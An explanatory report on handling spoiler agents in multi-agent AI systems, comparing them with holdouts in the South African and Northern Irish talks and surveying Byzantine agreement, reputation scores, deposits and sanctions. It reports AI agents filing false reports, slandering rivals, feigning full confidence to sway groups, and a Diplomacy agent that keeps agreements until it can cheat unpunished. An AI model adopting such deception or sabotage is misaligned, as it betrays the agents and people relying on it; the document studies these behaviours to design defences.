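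The bad agents broke the rules and filed false reports against competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, immediately removing any reported agent eliminated good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

The table shows how well five removal rules separated rule-breakers from other agents in these groups. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

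| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small model check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove agents whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Give less weight to agents with a record of false reports | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Do the same, with growing penalties for each false report | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

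Removing everyone who filed a mistaken report did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation, because honest agents made mistakes too. The last rule was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 tests, which included other kinds of bad agents.

Under that rule, a reporter's reliability after *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

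where *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new reporter starts at 0.67. If *k* is 3, a reporter with five confirmed and five false reports falls to 0.13, whereas it would still have 0.54 if both kinds of reports counted equally. A spoiler therefore can't offset a steady stream of lies with an equal number of accurate reports.

Half the agents in these simulations were bad, so the results don't show how well the rules would work if spoilers were rare.

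### What reputation scores can and can't detect

Chard and colleagues built a reputation system in which agents rate the other agents and tools they use. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so recent conduct counts most. A single rating has little effect, since the worst possible one lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.50 to 0.46.

In simulations, the system caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. But it could catch them only after they had started doing harm, so it would not prevent a betrayal that an agent had saved for its most valuable deal.

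Chard and colleagues found that cutting off agents with low reputations made liars much harder to detect. Their detection score combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favored partners with better reputations. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with any agent whose reputation was below a threshold, because suspects got no more work and so the system collected no more evidence about them. A custodian could instead give suspects small tasks that it can easily check.

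Slander did little damage while honest raters were clearly in the majority. Once there were almost as many slanderers as honest raters, the system wrongly condemned nearly all the honest agents. Groups that rely on informal gossip may also misjudge agents. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents learned to cooperate less with one that always defected, but they sometimes praised defectors or criticized cooperators.

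An agent's popularity is a poor substitute for a record of its conduct. On Moltbook, agents' popularity scores were almost unrelated to the ratings their comments received.

### What identity records and logs add

Lasting identities keep an agent from escaping a bad record and make it harder for one operator to pose as many raters. An operator that could create ten false identities might be able to ruin the reputation of a competitor rated by ten honest agents. Checking who controls each account helps prevent this, but a verified name doesn't show that the agent is competent or honest.

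Detailed logs can help show why an agent broke an agreement. Error becomes less likely if the agent overspends after someone has corrected its reading of the cap, and greed becomes more likely if its mistakes nearly always benefit its principal. During the research team's fight over the code, one auditor recorded the time of every change, which would have helped an outsider work out who had changed what.

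Srinivasan and colleagues similarly used transcripts to distinguish teams that never discovered a problem from teams that found one and did nothing. A list of finished tasks would not have shown the difference. But even a complete log leaves motives open to dispute, as the saboteur's diary did.

Past conduct may also be a poor guide to a new situation. *MiniRep* (2026) points out that how reliable language-model agents are depends heavily on the task, and that agents may change their behavior or coordinate with others. An operator can also replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. If the log records the model version and the type of task, the custodian can give less weight to a good record that an older version earned on different tasks.

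## Can the rules be written so that one agent cannot block or corrupt the outcome?

Good rules can stop one agent from blocking a decision and one liar from splitting the honest members of a group. But they can't make an agent honor an agreement it never joined, which matters most when the agreement protects something the agent can still use up.

Refusing and lying need different remedies. When an agent refuses to agree, the group can lower the number of votes needed to pass a plan. That doesn't stop an agent from voting for the plan and then telling each partner something different about it.

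### How South Africa's negotiators overrode holdouts

The parties that began negotiating in 1991 to end white-minority rule in South Africa wanted to include as many groups as possible, however little support each had. Under a unanimity rule, even the smallest group could have stopped the talks. The parties instead adopted *sufficient consensus*, under which the chair sought full agreement and, failing that, decided whether enough parties agreed for the talks to proceed. Barnes and De Klerk (2020), in *South Africa's multi-party constitutional negotiation process*, explain that no decision could pass without the support of both the government and the African National Congress (ANC), but that their support alone was not enough.

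The South African talks collapsed in 1992 and resumed the next year with 26 participants. Under the new rules, the chair had to try adjournments, expert committees and consultations with party leaders before overriding anyone. Dissenters could record an objection but had to let the talks continue. Eloff, who ran the administration of the talks, recalls in *The importance of process in the South African peace and constitutional negotiations* (2015) that in practice a proposal passed when the ANC and its allies agreed with the government and its allies.

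Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party, wanted stronger protection. In an annex to a draft of the *Standing Rules of Procedure* (1993), it proposed "material consensus", under which the others could not override a party on a decision that materially affected it. This would have protected minorities, but any party could have claimed that an important decision affected it, so parties would have regained most of their vetoes. The conference kept sufficient consensus, and Inkatha voted for the rules.

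In June 1993, Inkatha proposed delaying the choice of an election date until the parties had dealt with its demand for a federal constitution. According to the Supreme Court of South Africa's *Government of the Self Governing Territory of KwaZulu versus M J Mahlangu* (1993), 15 participants voted against the proposal, eight voted for it and three abstained. The chair ruled that the proposal lacked sufficient consensus, and Inkatha later left the meeting. The government of KwaZulu, the territory Inkatha controlled, asked the court to declare "sufficient consensus" too vague to guide a chair. The complaint had some force, since the rules defined the term only as enough agreement for the process to move forward, but the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

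The remaining parties agreed on an interim constitution that November. They could write it without Inkatha, but holding an election without Inkatha and the white far right was more dangerous. Barnes and De Klerk describe real fears of civil war. The ANC and the government therefore left both groups free to join, much as the UN did with the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and kept negotiating with them. Inkatha joined the election only days before voting began in April 1994.

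Eloff concludes that negotiators should use the rule with care. It kept small parties from blocking the talks to force concessions, but it also alienated Inkatha and the right-wing parties so much that they withdrew.

### Northern Ireland's numerical test

The negotiators in Northern Ireland replaced the chair's judgment with numbers. Under the *Rules of Procedure* (1996), a proposal had sufficient consensus if the parties supporting it met three conditions:

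- Together they had won a majority of the votes in the May 1996 election.
- They represented a majority of unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, and a majority of nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland.
- They made up a majority of the parties taking part.

The British and Irish governments also had to agree, except on how Northern Ireland would govern itself. If a delegation withdrew, the others could carry on.

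This test removed the small parties' vetoes but left each community with one. In July 1997, the two governments proposed a way to handle paramilitary disarmament during the talks. The *Draft Summary Record of Opening Plenary Session* (1997) lists four parties in favor, three unionist parties against and two abstaining. The proposal failed because it lacked a majority of the nine parties and because its opponents included the largest unionist parties.

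Two of those opponents, the DUP and the smaller UKUP, then walked out. They objected that Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), would enter the talks before the IRA had disarmed. The DUP said it "wouldn't be back", according to the republican newspaper An Phoblacht.

The Ulster Unionists had also voted against the proposal, but they stayed. In September, they and the SDLP, the main nationalist party, provided the sufficient consensus needed to open substantive talks. Sinn Féin voted against part of the motion (The Irish Times, *Parties agree finally to talks process after 16 months of wrangling*) but could not block it. After two weeks of intense bargaining (Conciliation Resources, 1999), the negotiators completed their agreement on April 10, 1998.

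The first two conditions counted voters rather than delegates in the room, so the walkout did not make them easier to meet. The parties that stayed still needed the support of most unionists. Groups of AI agents could use the same safeguard. A rule could require approval from 90% of the original members instead of 90% of those present, so that a majority could not reach the threshold by driving out its critics.

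A numerical rule also gives the chair less discretion to abuse. This matters among AI agents because, in the negotiation experiments, a spoiler that made the final decision did far more damage than one with an ordinary vote.

### What the Mitchell Principles required

Parties could vote against everything in Northern Ireland's talks, but they had to accept limits on their methods. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), led by the former US senator George Mitchell, recommended that every participant commit itself to six principles:

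- to resolve political issues only by democratic and peaceful means;
- to support the total disarmament of paramilitary groups;
- to let an independent commission verify that disarmament;
- to renounce force, and threats of force, as a way to influence the talks, and to oppose their use by others;
- to abide by any agreement and use only peaceful methods to try to change it;
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and take steps to prevent them.

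The two governments decided whether a party had broken these commitments. In early 1998, they excluded a small loyalist party and then Sinn Féin after killings by armed groups linked to those parties. Sinn Féin's suspension lasted 17 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sinn Fein Expelled From Talks*. Sinn Féin denied any link to the IRA and called the decision disgraceful, while the Ulster Unionists' leader thought the suspension was far too short. McKittrick reported in March that Sinn Féin had decided to return.

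A short exclusion with a return date gave Sinn Féin a reason to keep the IRA quiet. Permanent expulsion would have removed that reason. But the governments judging the disputed evidence also sponsored the talks and had their own interests.

An operator of AI agents could set similar conditions. The agents could vote as they liked but would agree not to impersonate one another or tamper with messages. They would also agree to contest a result only through an agreed procedure. The operator could check most of this in its logs without working out an agent's motives.

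### What a lower threshold gains and costs

In the earlier example of 50 agents that each block a plan with a probability of 2%, a unanimity rule lets the plan through only 36% of the time. If the group can override up to five blockers, the chance of success is the sum of the chances of having zero, one, two, three, four or five of them:

Σ C(50, *i*) × 0.02^*i* × 0.98^(50−*i*), for *i* from 0 to 5, which is about 0.9995.

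| Blockers the group can override | Votes needed | Chance that the plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 36.4% |
| 1 | 49 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 48 | 92.2% |
| 3 | 47 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 45 | 99.95% |

Most of the gain comes from the first two or three, so a group can keep a high threshold and still avoid most accidental vetoes.

These figures assume that the agents block independently. Suppose ten of the 50 run on the same model and always block together, again 2% of the time. When they do, the plan fails even if the group can override five blockers, so its chance of success can't exceed 98%. A principal that controlled six of the agents would also regain its veto. A group has to be able to override at least as many agents as are in the largest bloc it expects to act together.

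A lower threshold also weakens agents that demand payment for their votes. In the earlier example, three agents each wanted 40 credits from a plan worth 100. If the plan can pass even when any three members withhold their votes, the group can refuse all three demands.

Dropping the unanimity requirement lets a majority exploit a minority. A plan that gives 45 agents one credit each and takes 20 credits from each of the other five could pass with 45 votes, even though the group as a whole would lose 55 credits. A group can reduce this danger by limiting what a vote may decide. For example, 45 votes might be enough to set a project's start date but not to take credits from a member's own budget.

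Letting dissenters leave is another protection, but then the group loses their work, and perhaps a warning it should have heeded.

### Why one liar defeats three agents but not four

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that without signed messages, a group can guarantee agreement despite *f* liars only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members.

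Suppose agent A coordinates a project and tells B and C whether to start or wait. One of the three may be lying, and nobody knows which. A good procedure must ensure that the honest agents all do the same thing and that, if A is honest, they do what A told them.

B and C compare notes to check whether A told them the same thing. The table shows two situations that look identical to B.

| The liar | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said |
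|---|---|---|---|
| C | Start | Start | Wait |
| A | Start | Wait | Wait |

When C is the liar, B has to start, because an honest A told it to. But B can't tell this apart from the case where A is the liar, so it starts then too. When A lies, C hears "wait" from A and "start" from B. It would hear the same if A were honest and B were lying, so it has to wait. B therefore starts and C waits, even though both are honest. More messages don't help because the liar can keep its lies consistent.

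When a fourth agent, D, joins, each of B, C and D tells the other two what A said, then follows the majority of the three instructions it has heard. If A honestly says "start" and D lies about it, B and C each have two reports of "start" and one of "wait", so both start. If A lies by telling B and C to start and D to wait, the other three honestly report what they heard. Each then has two reports of "start" and one of "wait", so all three start.

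By the same formula, a group needs seven members to withstand two liars, and a group of 50 can withstand 16.

Signatures remove this limit, so the honest agents can agree however many liars there are. If nobody can forge A's signature on its instructions, C can't invent a message from A. If A signs contradictory instructions, B and C can show them to each other and both fall back on waiting. Signing a message takes little computation, but the group needs a reliable record of which signature belongs to which agent, and a time limit so that a silent agent can't hold up the rest.

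Neither method makes the agreed value true or fair. If A tells everyone that a supplier's price is $100 when it is really $80, all the honest agents will agree on $100.

### Selfish coalitions and agents with unknown aims

Lamport, Shostak and Pease assumed that honest agents would follow the procedure even if they could gain by cheating. The BAR model allowed for selfish participants but assumed that they did not collude. Ittai Abraham and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), proposed a standard that allows for both selfish coalitions and participants with unknown aims.

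A set of strategies is *(k,t)-robust* if it meets two conditions. Up to *t* agents can do anything without making the others worse off, and up to *k* agents acting together can't gain by abandoning their strategies, whatever those *t* agents do. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is only (1,0)-robust, because it covers one selfish agent acting alone and no agents with unknown aims.

In a hypothetical project, ten agents each earn 20 credits if everyone stays. An agent that leaves gets 10 credits elsewhere, and those that remain get nothing. No agent or coalition gains credits by leaving, so staying is safe against selfish coalitions of any size *k*. But if one agent leaves for a reason the designers did not foresee, the other nine lose everything, so *t* is 0. If the project could continue with nine members and still pay each 20 credits, it would withstand one such departure, and *t* would be 1.

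The size of *k* matters because two agents may gain by cheating together when neither could alone, for instance by vouching for each other's false spending records. Designers should count agents that answer to the same principal as one coalition.

Abraham and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, a group with more than 3(*k* + *t*) members can get the same results without a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. A group of 50 could in principle cope with a selfish coalition of ten (*k*) and another six agents with unknown aims (*t*). The weak point is that designers have to estimate both numbers, and what counts as a gain for the selfish agents, before the group starts work.

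### Can a group withstand six malicious agents out of seven?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents stayed reliable even when six were malicious, whereas the classical limit for a group that size is two.

In the first tests, the malicious agents seem to have been weaker models, not determined saboteurs. Zheng and colleagues chose ten math questions that strong models usually got right and weak ones often got wrong. Between 63% and 71% of the agents' initial answers were correct. If all six malicious agents had always been wrong, at most 14% would have been correct, so more than half of their answers must have been right.

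The results were weaker on ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer. The group's success rate ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on which agents could talk to each other. It was lowest when every message had to pass through a malicious agent at the center.

A later test was harder because only one agent in seven started with the right answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The agents chose the answer with the highest average probe score and got all ten math questions and all ten safety questions right, however they were connected. When agents instead stated their own confidence, groups answered 90% to 100% of the math questions correctly but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

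The probe made the difference because it can pick out a correct answer that only one agent holds. But it requires access to the inner workings of every agent, including the malicious ones. A marketplace that admits agents from rival companies would rarely have that access.

These results are consistent with the theorem because they concern a different problem. An honest agent can solve a math question itself and reject six wrong answers, but in the three-agent example, B can't work out what A told C. An agent also can't work out alone which of two equally good start dates is correct, because neither is until the group settles on one. The theorem also concerns procedures that work against every possible liar, and ten questions can't show that a procedure does. When six of seven agents are malicious, the main requirement of Byzantine agreement is met automatically, because the one honest agent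 has no other honest agent to disagree with.

Lee and colleagues defeated the stated-confidence method with a single saboteur that falsely claimed complete confidence. Their own method, in which agents score one another's answers, withstood the same saboteur.

That protection requires more model calls. Each agent makes one call to answer, then two more in every round, so *n* agents need *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls over *T* rounds. Seven agents need 49 calls over three rounds, compared with seven if each only answered once. The network also needs enough links that discarding suspicious answers doesn't cut some agents off from the rest.

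The number game that Berdoz and colleagues ran was closer to the theorem's problem, because no number was the correct one. Planted saboteurs usually kept the group from agreeing in time, but those agents had to reach agreement through discussion and voting. A safer design might let language models propose values and have ordinary software count votes, check signatures and run a proven agreement procedure.

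### Which agreements can go ahead without a holdout

A group can usually proceed without a holdout if the benefits go only to members. Agents from nine companies can share a database without a tenth company's agent if they can deny it access, though neither side then gets the other's data. Two agents can likewise make a sale without a third agent's consent.

A pact to protect a shared resource is different, because a holdout can keep taking from the resource. In the fishery simulation, five agents can safely catch a total of 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each. The table shows how much the pact's members could catch without depleting the lake if some agents stayed out and caught 20 tons each.

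| Agents outside the pact | Safe catch for each member |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 tons |
| 1 | 7.5 tons |
| 2 | 3.3 tons |
| 3 | None, and the lake still collapses |

The pact can survive one holdout if the other four cut their catch by a quarter. But the holdout then catches 20 tons while each of them catches 7.5, which gives them a reason to leave too. The holdout may also raise its catch once it sees that the others will make up for it.

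The agents could agree that the pact takes effect only if all five sign. No agent would then have to hold back while others took more, but each would have a veto again.

Enforcement is a better solution where it is possible. The operator of a shared pool of computing credits can use software to limit every agent's spending, whether or not the agent has signed the agreement. On the open internet, nobody can impose such a limit, so the members have to make joining more attractive than staying out.

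## Can a spoiler be bought off, taught or punished?

Payments and penalties can change the behavior of an agent that weighs gains against losses, though payments tend to fail in large groups unless an outsider funds them. Teaching has a weaker record, because language-model agents that cooperate in a well-behaved group often stop cooperating when they leave it. An agent whose principal wants the agreement to collapse may ignore all three.

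### Why paying one holdout can create others

The simplest inducement is a *side payment*, a transfer between parties on top of what the agreement gives them. Suppose one agent in a group of 50 stalls, and the operator gives it 10 extra credits. If it is a limited spoiler that needed exactly 10, it stops stalling.

But the other 49 agents may have learned that stalling gets an agent paid. If stalling costs an agent 2 credits, it is worth trying whenever the agent thinks the chance of receiving 10 credits is above 20%. If all 49 succeeded, the operator's bill would rise from 10 credits to 500. In Mozambique, RENAMO had no rivals to imitate, but it still kept asking for more as the UN kept paying.

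The operator can avoid rewarding obstruction by announcing in advance that it will pay any agent that meets a verifiable condition, such as staying under a spending cap. Stalling then earns nothing, but the operator also pays agents that would have complied anyway.

### Contracts between agents

Agents can also arrange payments among themselves. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 10 more points by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. Suppose two players agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 15 points. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. It earns a player 20 points instead of 15 if the partner cooperates, and 15 instead of 10 if the partner defects.

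*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four social dilemmas. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own points. The agents proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning one. The table compares contracts with other arrangements on a scale where 0% is what the agents would earn if they all defected and 100% is what they would earn if they all cooperated.

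| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No special arrangement | 7% |
| Partners change, and agents see their partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% |
| Partners change, and agents see only their partner's record | 32% |
| The same partners meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Agents can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Agents can agree on contracts | 80% |

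The gains from contracts were uneven. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o got less than half of the possible gain. A shrewd agent may therefore be able to use a contract to take value from a naive one.

None of these agents was instructed to prevent cooperation, and a real spoiler could refuse to sign a contract. One-sided promises are a poor substitute. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 economics result that players who can each commit to payments on their own will still fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

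### Why rewards fail in a large population

Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier theorem covered games in which nobody can single out a player for reward or punishment. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), they proved that letting members send money to those who contribute does not enable a large group to sustain cooperation if some members might never contribute or pay.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents can spend 10 credits on a shared project, and each contribution produces 20 credits of benefit, split equally among all 1,000. If 900 agents contribute, every agent receives 18 credits. The contributors gain 8 after subtracting what they spent, the 100 free riders gain 18, and the average gain across the whole group is 9.

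Rewards could leave one contributor with more than 18 credits, but the extra would have to come from other members. Payments within the group can't raise the average above 9, and an agent that neither contributes nor pays still has 18, so the others do worse on average than the free riders however they target their rewards. A selfish agent can then gain by joining the free riders, because one more is hard to notice in a large group.

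The theorem has three main conditions:

- **The game is symmetric.** Players can recognize one another, but they all face the same opportunities and are equally likely to be committed free riders.
- **The number of committed free riders is uncertain in a "smooth" way.** As in the earlier theorem, one more of them barely changes the odds.
- **Free riding is "population dominant".** A free rider always earns more than the group's average, by at least some fixed amount *c* times the share of players who do anything else.

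With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the group's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium can differ from what it would be if everyone were a free rider by at most

(1 − *z*) × *b* × Δ(1 + *c*)/*c*.

Here *z* is the chance that a given player is a committed free rider, and *b* is the most that one player can change the group's total payoff by changing its action. Δ again measures how noticeable one extra free rider is. As the group grows, Δ shrinks toward zero, so cooperation also shrinks toward zero.

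Fines work differently because they take money from the free riders themselves. A fine of 15 credits would leave each free rider in the example with 3, less than the 8 a contributor keeps. Even an agent that expected nobody else to contribute would rather spend 10 credits on the project than pay 15. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that fines make the project possible again, as long as free riders can't refuse to pay them.

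When agents deal in pairs, refusing to cooperate with a free rider can replace a fine. This works only if bystanders gain little from other agents' cooperation. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, the limit is 5 points per bystander for each act of cooperation. Above that, the free rider gains so much from cooperation between others that excluding it can't keep its payoff below the average.

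Rewards can also work if they come from outside the group. If agents know that a wealthy sponsor will pay every contributor, selfish agents can do best by contributing. In the example, the sponsor would have to pay each of them slightly more than 10 credits, or over 9,000 in total. A company might do this for its own agents. But if the money came from many sponsors, each of which might never pay, the arrangement would unravel like the original one.

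### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) used the game to study broken agreements. The agents were neural networks that learned from human games and then improved through trial and error. They negotiated through fixed types of proposals rather than in ordinary language.

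Each agreement covered two agents and one turn. In one version, a pair could agree to peace, which ruled out attacks on each other's territory. In another, they agreed on the exact move of every unit. Each agent simulated possible deals to find ones that would benefit both sides. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

Kramár and colleagues then added "deviators", which could break their agreements. The more sophisticated kind tested possible moves on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement, then chose the best one for itself. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

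One defense was to refuse all further deals with an agent that had broken an agreement (a "deviator"). "Sanctioning" agents went further and, for the rest of the game, chose moves that raised their own chance of winning or lowered the deviator's, giving equal weight to both. Refusing deals reduced the deviators' advantage, but sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won less often than a sanctioning agent did.

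Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until cheating offered a large immediate gain and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. It honored 99.8% of its peace agreements, and 99.7% of its agreements in the version where agents agreed on exact moves. It still won more often than the sanctioning agents, by 1.7% and 1.0% respectively.

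Sanctions can therefore deter nearly all cheating, but the remaining cases may matter most. With peace agreements, the adapted deviator first cheated around turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it cheated, although it was probably already ahead in many of them. An agent with an almost perfect record may be waiting to cheat until nobody can punish it.

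Sanctioning also hurt the agents doing it when many others cheated, which gave them a reason to stop. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* suggests that repeated games or reputation systems might be needed to sustain cooperation.

### Penalties among language-model agents

Researchers often study penalties with a *public goods game*. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's contributions declined when they could not punish one another and stayed high when they could.

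Small language models did not respond this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game with groups of four agents, each with 20 tokens a round. An agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. In the final round, agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less when punishment was available, depending on model size. In comparable experiments with people, punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

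Punishment may have failed to raise contributions partly because the agents targeted it poorly. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only agents using the largest model clearly directed punishment at low contributors, and their contributions still did not rise. All the models came from the older Qwen 2.5 family, so newer ones may target punishment better.

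The instructions also matter. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, when agents were told to maximize their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero even though the agents could punish one another. The threat of punishment does little if no agent expects the others to carry it out.

In another experiment, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Corrupted by Reasoning*) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group without sanctions. The table shows selected results, with figures from an earlier experiment on people.

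| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but almost never punished anyone. The reasoning model o1-mini mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. These results can't show how much the sanctions helped, because the agents chose their own group and the more cooperative ones may have preferred the one with sanctions.

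Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models. That difference may be fading, since Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected almost every time in one-round games, with or without reasoning.

Experiments with people are an unreliable guide to any of this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested whether models' contributions would decline over time, as people's usually do. Of the eleven models with complete results, one showed the decline, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three finished where they began.

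### Deposits that agents lose if they cheat

An operator can make a penalty more credible by collecting it in advance. Each agent's principal pays a deposit on joining and loses it if the agent breaks the agreement. If a breach would gain the agent *g*, and the operator detects breaches with probability *p*, a deposit of *D* deters the agent only if

*pD* > *g*.

If a breach is worth 30 credits and the operator detects 60% of breaches, the deposit must exceed 50 credits.

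This assumes that honest agents never lose their deposits. If the operator wrongly penalizes an honest agent with probability *q*, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit only from *q* to *p*, so the deposit must exceed *g*/(*p* − *q*). The table shows the result for a breach worth 30 credits when *q* is 5%.

| Breaches detected | Smallest deposit that deters | Average loss to an honest agent |
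|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 credits | 1.8 credits |
| 60% | 55 credits | 2.7 credits |
| 20% | 200 credits | 10 credits |

If the agreement is worth only 8 credits to an honest agent, the deposit in the last row would drive that agent away. The operator would do better to improve detection than to keep raising the deposit. The deposit also has to match the most valuable breach an agent could commit.

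Deposits have little effect on a determined total spoiler. If the chance of detection is 60%, a deposit would have to exceed 200 credits to deter the competitor that would gain the equivalent of 120 credits from the project's collapse. If honest members can't afford that much, no feasible deposit will deter it. A deposit also can't deter an outside spoiler, which never pays one.

The operator must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. An operator that keeps the money profits from finding breaches, while paying it to whoever reports the breach rewards false accusations. Sending it to a fund that neither the operator nor the reporter controls would avoid both problems.

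### Who pays for punishment?

When agents punish one another, each has a reason to leave the punishing to someone else. In the game that Teo used, every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up with 12 more than if it had contributed them. Another agent can remove 15 tokens from it by spending 5 of its own. If the offender then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three gains 8. After subtracting the 5 it spent, the punisher is only 3 tokens better off, while the two that did nothing keep the full 8.

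An operator that automatically collects fines avoids this problem, but someone still has to pay for monitoring. The operator can charge every member a fee, which makes the agreement less attractive to honest agents. It could also use the fines to pay for monitoring, but that income would disappear if the fines deterred violations.

Punishment can also provoke retaliation. Teo found little sign of it, but the agents in that experiment didn't know who had punished them. An agent that can identify its punisher may retaliate if it believes the punishment was unjust. An agent that wants to wreck the agreement could provoke punishments to start such a feud. This is another reason to have the operator impose penalties under published rules.

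### Teaching an agent and retraining it

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested one form of socialization, the influence of good examples. Groups of ten played a public goods game for ten rounds. Some groups included one or two players programmed to contribute everything they had in every round. All other players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

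Without these generous players, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One generous player almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Letting everyone see what each player contributed also stopped the decline.

The effect mostly disappeared when Hu and colleagues placed each agent in a one-round game with nine strangers and let it keep only a summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with generous partners contributed no more, on average, than those that had not. GPT-4.1 was the exception, contributing more if it had played with two generous partners and everyone's contributions had been public. The test was demanding because a one-round game offers no future benefit from cooperating.

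The generous players changed only what the models read during the game. Retraining changes a model's parameters, so its effects can persist when the agent joins a new group. Those effects can also be harmful. The agents that Ye and Steinhardt trained on harmful advice and insecure code later broke rules in unrelated simulations.

A custodian can retrain only the models it controls. Tewolde and colleagues note that training agents to be more cooperative depends on the goodwill of whoever builds or deploys them. A marketplace operator can't count on goodwill from a competitor that sent its agent to cause trouble.

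The operator may still influence which models principals choose. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The agents achieved 2% of the possible gain from cooperation with no special arrangement, and almost all of it when they could use contracts. Good rules can therefore favor cooperative agents without any retraining.

There is less evidence that agents can talk a spoiler out of obstruction. The greedy newcomer at the shared lake cut its catch after discussions with the others, but that was a single run. Explicit rules helped the clinic's agents, but those agents had no reason to resist them.

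### Which tool suits which spoiler?

| Spoiler | Most promising tool | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A single payment that meets a fixed demand | Weak: these experiments did not include an agent with a fixed demand |
| Greedy | Enforceable contracts, deposits or sanctions | Moderate for contracts and sanctions, but deposits rest on calculation |
| Total | Less access and no veto, with penalties only if they can exceed its gain | Weak: these experiments did not vary the penalty for a total spoiler |

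Paying a limited spoiler makes sense almost by definition, because its demand is fixed. But a greedy agent can pretend that its demand is fixed too, and Savimbi's supporters in Washington wrongly believed that his was. A small first payment gives the operator a chance to find out which kind of agent it is dealing with before committing more.

Stedman put socialization first for greedy spoilers, but for AI agents the evidence favors starting with penalties. The adapted deviator in Diplomacy adopted no norm of honesty, but it kept nearly all its agreements because breaking them rarely benefited it. Good examples and public records may help a group of mostly cooperative agents, but operators shouldn't expect the effect to last when the agents move elsewhere.

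The operator has to rely mainly on limiting the damage a total spoiler can do. It can cap the agent's spending, deny it a veto and keep it out of roles where it would check other agents' work. These measures don't depend on the agent's goals, so they also protect the group when the operator has mistaken a total spoiler for a greedy one.

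## Where does the comparison with civil war break down?

The comparison is weakest where it depends on the parties being separate, lasting and hard to stop. Whoever runs an AI agent can copy it overnight or switch it off, and neither is possible with an armed movement. Some of these differences make spoilers easier to manage and others harder. The comparison fits agreements *about* AI much better, because the parties to those are companies and governments.

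### Two security tests that went wrong

Much of the evidence comes from two incidents in July 2026. Both show how agents and their operators behave when agents break the rules, though neither involved an agent trying to wreck an agreement with other agents.

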